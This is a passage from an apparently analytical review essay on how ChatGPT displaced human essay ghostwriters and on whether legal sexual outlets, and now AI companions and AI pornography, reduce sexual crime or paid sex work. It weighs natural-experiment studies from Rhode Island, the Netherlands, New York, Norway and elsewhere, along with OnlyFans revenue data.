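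Economists have studied lawful freelance writing more carefully than the essay trade, using ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment. The results in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) all show a decline, but its size varies widely. In one study, freelancers in exposed writing work got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less. In another, writing posts on a large platform fell by 30 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The decline continued after the first year. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that content-writing posts on the freelance site Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. These studies make it more plausible that ChatGPT caused the Kenyan losses, but they don't measure those losses. Essay orders seem to have fallen further than lawful writing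 jobs, perhaps because a business that publishes its copy has more reason to care about quality than a student who only needs to pass.

### Did students cheat less?

A ghostwriter in the BBC report who hoped to leave the trade said he wouldn't want treatment from a nurse who had paid someone else to take the exams. The same concern would apply if a chatbot had taken them. The loss of the human trade did little to improve the quality of degrees unless the students who stopped buying essays began writing their own.

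School surveys from ChatGPT's first year are the usual evidence that AI did not increase cheating. Challenge Success, a nonprofit co-founded by Stanford's Denise Pope, asked students at three American high schools the same questions in anonymous surveys before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cheating stayed "relatively stable", with some shifts between types of cheating. The New York Times, as quoted by beSpacific, reported similar results from surveys in more than 40 high schools, where 60 to 70 per cent of students said they had recently cheated, about the same as in previous years.

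These surveys are good evidence against a sudden wave of new cheaters but much weaker evidence about how much cheating went on, because they count a student who copied a friend's homework once the same as one who hands in a chatbot's essay every week. The rate was already 60 to 70 per cent before ChatGPT existed, so most of the students likely to cheat were already counted. High schools were also not the essay mills' main market, at least in Spain, where the sites in the conference abstract mostly targeted undergraduates and postgraduates.

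The surveys also came early. Only 13 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for school in 2023, according to Pew Research Center polling described in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026). In Pew's latest survey, of 1,458 teenagers, 54 per cent used chatbots for schoolwork, and 10 per cent relied on them for most or all of it. Nearly 60 per cent said students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. That last figure may be too high because it relies on impressions of other people's behaviour. Self-reports may be too low because students who rely heavily on a chatbot may not think of it as cheating, as a comment on the survey in Education Week (2026) suggests.

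Many news reports from 2023 used a much higher figure from Study.com, an online learning platform. In January of that year, 53 per cent of the more than 1,000 students Study.com polled said they had used ChatGPT, then two months old, to write an essay. Pew's 13 per cent covers a different group of students, but the gap is so wide that Study.com's respondents were probably unusually keen users.

Essays are better evidence than self-reports. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers six years of applications checked with GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays in the three cycles before ChatGPT's release. From 2023, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose by around 20 percentage points, even though applicants now had to attest that they had not used generative AI. False positives are unlikely to explain the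 rise, since the earlier rate was near zero. But GPTZero doesn't detect human ghostwriting, so the results can't show how many of these applicants would previously have paid for help.

The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) counted almost 7,000 proven cases of AI cheating at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Traditional plagiarism fell markedly, so AI seems to have displaced copying as well as buying essays. These figures are limited to cases the universities could prove.

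The evidence suggests that human ghostwriting shrank while the total amount of work that students submitted but did not write grew. The size of that growth is unknown because none of these sources surveyed comparable groups of university students about both bought and AI-written essays before and after 2022.

### Why the switch was so fast

Essay buyers wanted only a document to hand in and placed no value on human authorship in itself, whereas a client who pays for sex or company may care a great deal that the provider is human. The mills' practices show how little the author mattered, since customers chose between fake photographs and could not tell whether the person behind an account had earned its reviews. But the customers who stayed longest seem to have been those who knew their writer. One Kenyan in King's film, Chege, worked for the same student for years and earned enough to buy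 a car and send his sister to university.

Price and speed also drew students to chatbots. Kate, a student in the film, did not have the $300 she needed for a final paper, so she sold nude pictures of herself online. A chatbot would have written a draft in seconds for free, and she would not have had to deal with a company that kept her name and paper on file.

For a while, lecturers were less likely to flag human writing than AI writing. This is why Harold went back to his Kenyan writers, and it helps explain the partial recovery in 2023. But that advantage depended on the software being weak, and human writers lost the routine essays first, then harder ones as the models improved. In Times Higher Education's *Essay mills 'under threat from rise of ChatGPT'* (2023), Lancaster predicted that run-of-the-mill essays "just won't have a market" and that sellers would have to offer something special.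 Carrigan thinks students could not hope to get a good essay from a title alone until models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT 5.2 arrived. By August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum.

### What the writers did next

Some of the writers' losses came from others in the trade using ChatGPT. Collins began using it to produce material he had previously bought from other freelancers, so they lost work even when an American student still placed an order with him.

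Much of the work that remains is "humanising", or editing AI text so that it passes as human-written to detectors and lecturers. Reports of the pay conflict. Mary, a writer in Nakuru, told The Standard in 2023 that she earned around 300 shillings for editing a machine draft, compared with 500 to 700 for researching and writing a paper herself. Kingori says writers charge more for humanising because they have to check every reference and catch fabricated material. Mary may have been doing lighter edits than Kingori has in mind. One writer told the Times that she drafts with AI and rewrites by hand, and that business was as good as ever. Another, Kevin, told People Daily that he sells premium editing but can't get that work consistently, because "everyone is trying to do the same".

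Others have moved into search-engine copywriting or virtual assistance, which software is also taking over. They start with little to show for their years of work, since they can hardly put ghostwritten essays on a CV. Bundi has a public health degree from 2015 that he has never used. His classmates who stayed in the field have been promoted, and he told the Times that if he went back he would start at entry level, under someone who graduated last year.

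## Did earlier legal outlets reduce sexual crime and exploitation?

Unlike a ghostwriter's lost sales, a rape that a man decided not to commit leaves no record, so researchers compare a whole city's or country's crime figures from before and after a legal outlet opened. Legislators, judges and city councils have made several such comparisons possible, usually while pursuing other goals. None involved AI, and in most cases the outlet was a person selling sex, but these cases are still the nearest thing to a population-level test of the outlet hypothesis.

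### Rhode Island's accidental experiment

In 1980 Rhode Island's legislators wanted to get prostitutes off the streets of Providence. They reduced street soliciting from a felony to a misdemeanour so that courts could process cases faster, but in the rewrite they also deleted the words that made prostitution itself a crime. Members of that legislature say they never meant to legalise prostitution. Almost nobody made use of the gap until 2003, when police arrested a dozen massage-parlour workers and a judge ruled for the defence. Indoor prostitution was then legal in practice until the state banned it again in 2009.

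The economists Cunningham and Shah (2014), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, treated those six years as a natural experiment. They first checked whether the market had changed, and found that the indoor trade had grown. Prostitution arrests fell by about 45 per cent relative to other states. Massage parlour adverts in a Providence newspaper rose from about 6 a week to 12.5, while restaurant adverts barely changed. Prices fell by about 15 per cent.

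An earlier version of *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* (2017) used synthetic control, the method List used on India's TikTok ban, to estimate the change in reported rapes in Rhode Island. The weighted average of states that best matched Rhode Island's previous record was 60 per cent South Dakota, with Idaho and Iowa making up the rest. Compared with that average, Rhode Island had 824 fewer reported rapes from 2004 to 2009, which is 31 per cent fewer. The estimate in the published version is 30 per cent. Robbery, murder, assault, burglary and car theft showed no similar drop.

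With only one treated state, the usual significance tests are of little use. Cunningham and Shah instead treated each of the other states as if it had decriminalised in 2003 and measured how far it then diverged from its synthetic version. Of 42 states, only Arkansas diverged further than Rhode Island, and reported rape had gone up there. A result as extreme as Rhode Island's would occur by chance about once in 21 tries, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

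The evidence that Rhode Island's rape rate fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, plotted the raw figures and found that the 2003 rate was unusually high, so measuring from that year gives a very steep decline. The state recorded 39.3 rapes per 100,000 people in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004.

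This objection doesn't invalidate the study, because synthetic control doesn't simply measure from 2003, but it does affect the estimate. If 824 rapes are 31 per cent of the expected total, the model expected about 2,660 over six years, or roughly 42 per 100,000 people a year in a state of just over a million. The actual rate was about 29. The expected rate is close to the average for 2002 and 2003, which is raised by the unusually high 2003 figure, and well above the rates for 2001 and 2002. Compared with 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was about a quarter lower.

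Lachapelle and colleagues also say that Cunningham and Shah got the date wrong, since the law changed in 1980. This criticism is weaker, because Cunningham and Shah describe the 1980 amendment at length and argue that police went on arresting massage-parlour workers until the court stopped them. The relevant date is when the outlet became easier to use, and the adverts grew after the ruling. One of the critics, Donna Hughes, sits on the board of a campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, but that is no reason to ignore her plots of official data.

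If the outlet reduced rape, rape should have risen again after it closed. In a later review, *The Economics of Sex Markets*, Cunningham and Shah report some suggestive evidence that it did after 2009, but they had too few years of data to say more.

### Why might rape have fallen?

Cunningham and Shah suspect that some violent men bought sex instead of committing rape once paid sex became cheaper and easier to get, though they call this part of their paper only suggestive. They also considered other explanations. Police who no longer had to raid massage parlours might have caught more rapists, but a narcotics and organised-crime unit had made those raids, and other officers handled rape cases. Sex workers might have become safer, but few of them had reported rapes to begin with, so even a large improvement would barely change the official count.

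Their positive evidence for substitution is weak. A sex worker in a documentary about Rhode Island said she believed some of her clients would otherwise have raped other women. In a 1992 national survey, men who admitted forcing a woman to have sex were 18 percentage points more likely to have paid for sex. But that correlation would also appear if buying sex encouraged violence, or if the same kind of man tends to do both. It shows only that the two groups overlap, which substitution requires.

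Gonorrhoea among women also fell, by 39 per cent in the working paper, but probably for a different reason. The women who entered the trade after 2003 came mostly from groups with lower infection rates, and clients reported fewer high-risk acts. The newcomers added purchases, but the average risk of each purchase fell by enough to reduce total infections.

In Indonesia, local officials in one district of East Java suddenly criminalised sex work while neighbouring districts did not. According to Cunningham and Shah's review, infections among sex workers, measured with biological tests, rose by 58 per cent because condoms became harder to get. Women who left sex work earned less and had more trouble paying for their children's schooling, and their children became more likely to work. This supports Danaher's worry about women who lose their clients to machines, although a police crackdown is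 a much harsher way to lose them.

### Street zones in Dutch cities

Between 1983 and 2004, nine Dutch cities opened a *tippelzone*, an area where street prostitution was legal at night. The zones were usually on industrial land outside the centre. They had washrooms, clean needles, medical help and a separate area where women could take clients, and police watched the zones more closely than other areas.

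*Street Prostitution Zones and Crime* (Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw, 2017) compared the 25 largest Dutch cities from 1994 to 2011, using the difference-in-differences design that Brown and colleagues later applied to pornography sites. In the first two years after a city opened a street prostitution zone, registered sexual abuse and rape fell by 30 to 40 per cent across the city. From the third year on, the combined figure was no different from before the zone opened. Theft and public-order offences did not change, so a general crackdown on crime is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

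Over all years combined, sexual abuse fell by about a third, while rape hardly changed. Rape did fall in the first two years, but the estimate is clearly different from zero only in cities whose zones were open to any worker.

Those percentages come from small numbers. A medium-sized city with a zone recorded about 26 cases of sexual abuse and rape a year, so a fall of a third means eight or nine fewer. Statistics Netherlands had also rounded every annual count to the nearest five, and most of the evidence comes from five cities. Bisschop and colleagues tested their results by assigning imaginary zones to cities that never had one. They found that chance would produce a fall this large in abuse and rape together about 9 per cent of the time. Chance was much less likely to produce the fall in sexual abuse alone.

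The paper offers two explanations for why the effect faded. Competition may have pushed some women out of the zones to less protected places. Or the zones may have diverted potential offenders only while the thrill was new. The crime records don't identify victims, so nobody can tell whether the women spared from sexual crime were sex workers or other women.

Several cities had let anyone work in the zone but later introduced licences, partly to keep out foreign women working illegally. In Nijmegen, the number of women fell from over 80 a month to about 35, and the average number of clients fell by about a third. Registered sexual abuse rose by about half after cities introduced licences. This suggests that the supervised space had been protecting the women who now had to work elsewhere, though it would also fit the idea that clients who lost their outlet became more dangerous. Closing a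 zone had no detectable effect, but only the three largest cities closed theirs in time for the study, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise.

### The dispute over New York's strip clubs

The boldest result comes from New York. Ciacci and Sviatschi (2021), in *The Effect of Adult Entertainment Establishments on Sex Crime*, matched the opening dates of strip clubs, gentlemen's clubs and escort services with precinct police records from 2004 to mid-2012. They concluded that sex crime in a precinct fell by 13 per cent one week after a venue opened, because potential offenders went to the venues, and that openings had no effect on other crime.

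*Registering a proposed business reduces police stops of innocent people?* (del Pozo, Moskos and colleagues, 2023) argued that the study had measured neither openings nor sex crimes. Brandon del Pozo, a public health researcher, had spent 19 years in the New York police. For most venues, the study used the date the business registered with the state as the opening date. But the city's guide for new businesses lists registration as the second step, before finding premises, passing inspections and hiring staff. A club that wanted to sell alcohol also had to register before applying for a liquor licence, which took at least 24 weeks, so most such clubs would have had no customers a week after registering.

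The study's crime data were records of police stops. Officers fill in a form when they stop someone on suspicion, and they made no arrest in about 94 per cent of all such stops. A search for one attacker can produce several forms, one for each man stopped because he resembles the description, and the study would count each form as a separate crime.

Ciacci and Sviatschi answered an earlier draft of this critique in *Comment to* (Ciacci and Sviatschi, 2022). They point out that the 94 per cent figure covers stops for every kind of crime, and that many sex crimes never lead to an arrest because victims are afraid to cooperate. They say the result held when they used police complaints instead of stops. Counting only stops that led to a sex-crime arrest gave a smaller effect that was statistically compatible with the original. If the complaint data are sound, they resolve much of the objection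 about crime.

Their defence of the dates is much less convincing. They note that escort agencies and some strip clubs sell no alcohol, and that controlling for the number of liquor licences in a precinct left the result unchanged. But this control does not establish when any particular club opened. To show that licences need not come long after registration, they cite a bakery in Queens that got its liquor licence in 2002 and registered with the state in 2007. The bakery had presumably been trading for years before it registered, which makes registration seem an even worse guide to opening dates.

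Researchers often argue that errors of this kind only make an effect look smaller, as Ciacci and Sviatschi do about venues missing from their list. A 2023 post on a statistics blog, *No, this paper on strip clubs and sex crimes was never gonna get retracted*, calls that belief mistaken. The belief is especially wrong for the dates. If venues open an unpredictable number of months after they register, a real one-week effect would be spread over those months. A sharp fall one week after registration would then need another explanation, and chance is the obvious candidate. Of the three studies on outlets and sexual violence, Ciacci and Sviatschi's deserves the least weight.

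### Legal prostitution and trafficking

Rape is only one of the harms at issue. Traffickers supply some of the people who sell sex, and a legal trade could either take their customers or bring them more. Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2013), in *Does legalized prostitution increase human trafficking?*, separate two effects. A substitution effect reduces trafficking because buyers prefer legal sellers. A scale effect increases it because the whole market grows, and some of the extra demand falls on trafficked people. The relation is simple:

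trafficked purchases = all purchases × trafficked share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers make 1,000 purchases a week before legalisation and 20 per cent of them, or 200, involve trafficked people. If legalisation cuts that share to 12 per cent but the market grows to 1,800 purchases, 216 involve trafficked people. Trafficking has risen even though each purchase is much less likely to involve a trafficked person. This happens whenever the market grows by a factor larger than the old share divided by the new one, which here is 20 ÷ 12, or growth of more than two-thirds.

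Cho and colleagues compared up to 150 countries and found that, on average, those with legal prostitution report larger inflows of trafficked people. They conclude that the scale effect outweighs the substitution effect. But market growth varies widely between places. After decriminalisation, massage parlour adverts doubled in Rhode Island, while New Zealand's market hardly grew, according to research cited in Cunningham and Shah's review. With the hypothetical shares above, trafficking would fall in a country where the market grew as little as New Zealand's.

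The more serious problem is that the finding concerns reported inflows, as The Monkey Cage's *Legalized Prostitution Increases Human Trafficking* (2013) notes. Traffickers hide their victims, so a country's figure depends on how hard its police look, how it defines trafficking, whether victims come forward and whether anyone keeps a record. Each of these can change with the law on prostitution. A government that licenses brothels may inspect them and find victims that a country with a total ban would miss, which would make legalisation look worse than it is. Or it may stop looking because it assumes a legal trade is free of trafficking, which would make legalisation look better than it is. Bisschop and colleagues call cross-country results of this kind inconclusive for this reason.

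The study also compares countries at a single point in time. A rich country on a migration route may attract traffickers regardless of its laws, and statistical controls for wealth and similar factors can only partly correct for this. Cho and colleagues add case studies of individual countries, but these have the same reporting problem.

Legal prostitution also covers very different systems. Bisschop and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Lee and Persson in which legalisation without licences can increase trafficking, while licensing sellers after a background check reduces it compared with a total ban. So even a correct average across countries with legal prostitution would be a poor guide to any one of them.

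### Pornography, broadband and violent films

Pornography is more like the AI products than prostitution is, because users don't have to meet anyone. The Czech Republic moved from a ban to ready availability around the end of communist rule. Afterward, police recorded significantly fewer cases of child sexual abuse and indecent exposure, and about as many rapes as before. Non-sexual violence rose significantly over the same period. The contrast matters because a general breakdown of order should have raised sexual crime too. In official records from Japan, Hong Kong, Shanghai, Croatia and Finland, sexual crime also fell as pornography spread.

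These studies compare a country with its own past, and the Czech comparison begins under a police state. The courts, the press, the economy and people's trust in the police all changed along with the pornography law. If families became less willing to report child abuse, recorded cases would fall even if children were no safer. No other country served as a control, so it is impossible to say what would have happened if the ban had continued.

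A better comparison, from Norway, found the opposite. The state rolled out broadband between 2000 and 2008 with limited funding, so some places got it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to local demand. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) used these differences in timing as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of internet use on crime. It found that more internet use led to substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

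They describe three ways this could happen: victims may find it easier to report, offenders may find it easier to meet victims (a "matching effect"), and the internet may make some people more inclined to offend. They conclude that this last, direct effect is real, and that pornography is a plausible cause. Charges and convictions also rose, which suggests that the result reflects more than extra complaints. This evidence is not conclusive, since more complaints naturally lead to more charges.

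Broadband gave Norwegians access to pornography, but also to chat rooms, dating sites, and new ways to spend an evening. The study therefore provides strong evidence about the effect of broadband as a whole, but only weak evidence about which part of the internet was responsible. The direct effect is also what remains after adjusting for reporting and matching, so it includes any error in those adjustments.

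Violent films are less closely related to sex but have the clearest mechanism. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004 on days when violent blockbusters drew large audiences with assaults on other days. For every extra million viewers, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by a larger percentage between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended.

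Dahl and DellaVigna explain the fall in assaults in those later hours without assuming that the violence on screen calmed the audience. Violent films attract violent people, who drink less when they spend the evening in a cinema instead of a bar, and so are less likely to hit someone on the way home. The study finds indirect evidence that the violence itself makes viewers more aggressive, as laboratory experiments suggest, but the evening away from bars outweighs this effect, so violent crime still falls. It found no sign of a delayed increase over the next three weeks, but its design can't detect later effects.

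### Why the results conflict

The studies counted different things over very different periods.

| Change | What the researchers counted | Result | Time after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal indoor prostitution, Rhode Island | Reported rapes | Fewer | Six years |
| Street zones, Dutch cities | Registered sexual abuse and rape | Fewer, then back to normal | Two years, then later years |
| New adult venues, New York | Police stops, complaints | Fewer | One week |
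| Legal prostitution, many countries | Reported trafficking inflows | More | None: one comparison between countries |
| Legal pornography, Czech Republic | Police records of sexual crime | Less child abuse, rape unchanged | Many years |
| Broadband, Norway | Reports, charges and convictions | More | Up to eight years |
| Violent films, United States | Assaults | Fewer | Hours, up to three weeks |

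Changes in how often victims report crimes can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. If legalisation made sex workers more willing to go to the police, as most researchers expect, that alone should have raised Rhode Island's official count, so the recorded fall is probably real and may understate the true one. Czech reporting could have changed in either direction. New York's data on police stops don't depend on victims coming forward, but they measure what officers do rather than how many crimes occur.

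Some of the conflict comes from timing. A cinema takes a man off the street the same evening. But in their Washington Post piece *Is opening more strip clubs one way to reduce sex crimes?*, Ciacci and Sviatschi (2021) acknowledge the theory that such venues encourage assault by teaching men to see women as sex objects. A study that looks one week after a club opens could not detect that effect. In the Dutch zones, a reduction of a third over the first two years later disappeared, which is a reason not to extrapolate from short studies.

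But time alone can't explain the conflict, because Rhode Island and Norway were both followed for years, with opposite results. The difference is probably in the product. Legal prostitution made a substitute for coerced sex cheaper and may have made sellers safer, while broadband gave offenders a way to find victims. Comparisons between people or places at one moment also disagree with comparisons over time. Cho found in later work that prostitution and sexual violence go together under prohibition, which looks like complementarity, but violence fell in the Dutch cities after a legal zone opened. If violent places also have more prostitution for some shared reason, the two will look like complements at any one moment, whatever the effect of opening an outlet.

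Even full agreement on sexual violence would leave open whether legal outlets reduce exploitation. In Rhode Island, rape fell while more women sold sex, which is a mixed result at best for someone who considers every purchase a harm.

### What carries over to an AI product

An AI companion or image generator is nearly free, private and made to order. Several of the mechanisms above depended on outlets having none of these features.

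The Dutch zones had police, nurses and a lit place to take a client. Some of the fall in violence may have come from this protection, which a chatbot doesn't give to women who still work on the street. An AI product could reproduce only the part of the effect that came from men changing their behaviour, and neither the Dutch nor the Rhode Island study could measure that part separately.

The cinema effect may also transfer poorly to AI products. A film occupies a whole evening in a public place where nobody is drinking much. Someone can use an app for ten minutes at home while drinking, and a partner or child at risk is likely to be there. Heavy users may spend whole evenings on it, which might help men who would otherwise be looking for a fight. But the films worked because their audience was already violent, so anyone who cites the film study in favour of AI products has to show that dangerous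 people use them during the hours when they would otherwise be likely to hurt someone.

An AI outlet may reach potential offenders whom earlier outlets missed, because a man unwilling to be seen entering a strip club or approaching a street worker can use an app in private. It will also reach a great many harmless people, and on the net-change account, the gain would be canceled if even a small fraction of them developed a taste for the harmful version. None of these studies measures that fraction.

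If the Dutch zones' effect faded because the novelty wore off, an AI product that can generate new material for each user might keep its effect for longer. It might also lead users to make more extreme requests. Both are guesses, since every outlet in the table offered much the same thing to everyone.

The Norwegian result applies only partly to AI. A stand-alone chatbot doesn't put potential offenders in touch with victims, so it has no such matching effect. It could still directly affect people's inclination to offend, and a customisable product might strengthen that effect.

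The scale effect would also have to work differently for AI companions. Cho and colleagues argue that legalisation removes risk and stigma for buyers across the whole trade, and that some of the new buyers end up with trafficked women. Paying for an AI companion does not change the law on paying a person for sex. AI companions could enlarge the human trade only by acting as a gateway to it or by normalizing it, and both effects are less certain than those of a change in the law.

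The starting point has also changed. Czechs went from a ban to open sale, and the earliest Norwegian users went from slow connections to fast ones. People who take up AI pornography today already have unlimited free pornography, and even Pornhub's exit from much of the United States reduced viewing only slightly. Adding AI pornography to that supply should therefore change sexual crime less than the first arrival of pornography did, whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. The exception would be material that the legal supply does not contain, such as images of children. Recorded child abuse in the Czech Republic fell during a long period when possessing child abuse images was not a crime, which suggests that access to such images may reduce abuse. But those images recorded the abuse of real children, some of them perhaps in other countries, where Czech police would not have counted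 the crime.

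## Do AI companions and AI pornography reduce paid sexual work?

In Rhode Island and the Dutch cities, the outlet was a person selling sex, and AI companions and AI pornography might take that person's customers. No study appears to have measured whether they do so for sex sold in person. There is more data on online sexual work. Fans' spending on OnlyFans is still growing, though far more slowly than in 2021, while many performers say they earn less than they did a year earlier. AI is one of several possible reasons, and performers also use it themselves.

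### Why machines might take over

Danaher set out both sides of the argument in 2014, before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. He defines a sex robot as anything people use for sexual stimulation that looks human, moves in a human-like way and has some artificial intelligence. The definition includes virtual robots, so an AI companion with an animated body fits it and a text-only chatbot comes close.

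Danaher took the displacement hypothesis from Levy and from Yeoman and Mars, and found that it depends on two claims. One is the transference thesis, the claim that whatever leads people to buy sex from humans will also lead them to want it from robots. Levy identifies four kinds of motive. Some clients want an emotional bond with the person they pay, or a convincing performance of one. Some want variety in partners or sexual acts. Others want sex without the obligations of a relationship, and others can't find a partner because of isolation, disability, age or long working hours.

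The other claim, the advantages thesis, is that robots will meet these wants better than humans do. Where prostitution is illegal, a client risks arrest for paying a woman but usually not for using a machine. Levy reported that businesses in Japan and Korea were already renting out sex dolls for that reason. The thesis also includes Yeoman and Mars's hopes about trafficking and disease, though Danaher points out that clients who share a badly cleaned robot could still infect one another. Manufacturers can also program robots to suit each user and make as many as they can sell.

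Together, the two claims still don't account for clients who want both robots and paid sex with women. A man who pays for sex because he likes variety may add a robot and keep seeing women as often as before. If trying the robot makes him more adventurous, so that he pays for sex more often, the robot is a complement to paid sex.

### Why human sex work might survive

Danaher's alternative, the resiliency hypothesis, also has two parts. One is the human preference thesis, which holds that most people would choose a human over a robot if everything else were equal. People care where things come from as well as what they are like. They value an original painting above a perfect copy, and a robot that could pass for a woman would still lack a human history.

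Danaher also cites the uncanny valley, the unease that many people feel at a figure that is almost human. Some experiments suggest that this unease comes from seeing one thing as belonging to two categories. If so, it could last for as long as the client knows he is with a machine, though engineers tend to assume that a good enough likeness will remove it.

In a 2013 Huffington Post and YouGov poll, 9 per cent of people said they would have sex with a robot, 81 per cent said they would not and 10 per cent were unsure. Danaher treats these results cautiously because people may not admit what they would do and the question didn't explain what a sex robot was. A bigger weakness, as evidence about prostitution, is that the poll covered the general public, most of whom never pay for sex. The 9 per cent who said yes could include nearly every client, so a useful poll would have to ask people who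 buy sex.

Danaher's increased supply thesis is that people who lose other jobs will turn to selling sex. He expects them to look for work that customers prefer a human to do, that needs little training and that pays comparatively well, and prostitution meets all three conditions.

Danaher expects human sellers to compete with the robots by adopting safer practices, offering more variety and cutting prices. But if sex workers keep their clients only by charging less, the trade survives and its workers are poorer. Danaher also notes that mass unemployment could undermine the whole argument, because it would produce more sellers and fewer customers with money to spend, and much cheaper robots might then win the remaining customers.

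### Did dolls and vibrators shrink prostitution?

In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, a 2015 paper that proposed a campaign against sex robots, Richardson rejects Levy's suggestion that such robots could reduce prostitution. Shops have sold sex dolls and vibrators for decades, and Richardson finds no corresponding fall in the number of people who buy sex. Richardson cites figures from a British literature review showing that the share of men who reported ever paying for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. Richardson also argues that new technology has generally helped the sex industry to grow.

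The objection is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks displacement is certain, but it does not show that dolls had no effect, because nobody knows how many men would have paid for sex if dolls had not existed. Some of the rise may also come from men becoming more willing to admit paying for sex.

The same history counts equally against the prediction that artificial substitutes expand prostitution. Decades of artificial products have not visibly reduced or increased it, and the simplest reading is that they had little effect in either direction. Richardson's evidence for expansion comes mainly from the internet, which helps buyers and sellers find each other, just as broadband may have helped Norwegian sex offenders find victims. A doll or a stand-alone chatbot doesn't do this.

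Dolls are also an imperfect guide to AI companions because they can't talk. Richardson quotes one buyer who compared prostitution to masturbating without using his hand, and another who said it was like renting a girlfriend or wife from a catalogue. Richardson presents these remarks as evidence that buyers treat the seller as a thing, but they also suggest that the two men wanted different products. The first could already have bought a doll but paid a woman instead. Companion apps now sell something close to what the second described.

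The sex robot industry's health claims had no better support. In a 2018 editorial, the doctors Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley looked for evidence of promised benefits such as safer sex and therapeutic effects, and found none. Their result reflected a lack of research more than evidence of harm, and it concerned physical robots, which few people had used.

### Which motives can a chatbot satisfy?

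In 2014, Danaher thought that three of Levy's four motives for buying sex would transfer to machines fairly easily, and that the emotional bond would be the hard one. AI companions have reversed that order, because they offer affection and attention at any hour but cannot provide physical sex. They should therefore compete first with sexual work that consists of talk and pictures, and much less with sex in person.

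*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, reports that about half the users of Replika, a well-known companion app, say they have a romantic relationship with the character they created. It also reports that people spend nearly four times as long with companions as with chatbots like ChatGPT. These figures show that the apps meet a desire that some clients also bring to sex workers, but most people who chose a companion app may never have considered paying for sex. The most important number for the net-change account is how many companion users already buy sex, which no representative survey seems to have measured.

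Danaher drew on studies of why people buy sex, all from before 2014, and many of them relied on interviews with clients of street workers or brothels. These clients may have different motives from subscribers who pay a performer for messages.

### Would people choose an AI nude over a real one?

Picture ratings are a more direct test of the human preference thesis. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) asked 649 Czech adults attracted to women, 604 of them men, to rate 30 still images of naked women for realism, beauty, sexual attractiveness and pleasantness. There were five images in each of six categories: ordinary photographs, photographs of women who appeared to have had cosmetic surgery, AI images, older computer graphics, sex dolls, and hentai (Japanese cartoon pornography).

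Participants rated the photographs as more realistic than the AI images, but they rated the AI images highest on the other three measures. The AI images averaged about 4.0 on a five-point pleasantness scale, and the ordinary photographs averaged about 3.5. Men and women ranked the categories similarly. Older participants found both the photographs and the AI images more attractive than younger participants did.

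In this study, looking more real did not make a picture more appealing. However, the comparison slightly favours AI, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers made and chose the pictures. They generated three images for each figure and kept the best one. Three of their five written instructions to the software asked for an attractive face, and two asked for a smile. They also edited the photographs, removing tattoos and jewellery and adjusting skin tone. Recruitment relied partly on a volunteer database for sex research, so people with unusual sexual interests were probably over-represented.

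The study also doesn't test Danaher's point about origins, because the researchers didn't tell participants which images were AI-generated. Zakreski and colleagues mention research in which people generally preferred AI images of food to photographs, but less so when they knew the images were AI-generated. If the same applies to nudes, a customer who knows that a performer doesn't exist may value her less than these ratings suggest. Participants also rated free pictures, which is very different from deciding whom to pay.

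When the researchers surveyed participants in late 2023, 60 per cent of those who had ever watched pornography had never seen any made with AI. Under 4 per cent saw it often, while 76 per cent often saw images of real people. AI pornography could hardly have taken much of the market by then. The tools have improved a great deal since, so these figures are useful as a baseline but a poor guide to use in 2026.

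### Sex sold in person

No study appears to have measured whether AI companions change how often people pay for sex in person. Unpublished work may exist, but the published arguments on both sides still rely on motives, analogies and opinion polls.

The effect of AI companions on paid sex is hard to measure partly because they reached most countries at about the same time. Researchers could track massage parlour adverts and prices, as Cunningham and Shah did in Rhode Island, but they would have no city without AI companions for comparison. A regulator could create a natural experiment by blocking a popular app in one country. A company could also create one by suddenly removing sexual conversation from its product, provided that researchers had figures on paid sex from before the change.

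Asking sex workers would also help, since they know whether regular clients have stopped coming. They don't always know why, because a client who switches to an app has no reason to tell them, and one who loses his job may also stop coming without explanation.

AI could increase harm if it takes customers from online performers before it affects in-person sex work. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation by a campaigner for sex workers' rights, describes online work as still the safest option for many sex workers, because they can vet clients and control when and how they work. If online performers lose income to AI, some may turn to selling sex in person, which is more dangerous. This is conjecture, based on chatbots being able to replace some online interaction but not physical contact. Measuring only the online market could show falling sales but would miss this shift.

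### Subscription sites

Performers on subscription sites sell pictures, videos and private messages, all of which AI can now imitate. OnlyFans is the easiest of these sites to study because its British parent company, Fenix International, publishes annual accounts. Net Influencer's *OnlyFans Reports 9% Revenue Growth To $7.2B In 2024* gives annual revenue growth of 118 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, then 16 per cent in 2022, 19 per cent in 2023 and 9 per cent in 2024.

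The sharpest slowdown therefore came before generative AI could have caused it, because the company's 2022 financial year ended on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second slowdown, in 2024, coincided with the spread of AI companions and image generators.

Figures for 2024 come from Net Influencer and RTÉ (2025). Figures for 2025 come from Everything-PR, a public relations trade site that collected press reports of the accounts. The average in the last column is the payouts divided by the number of accounts.

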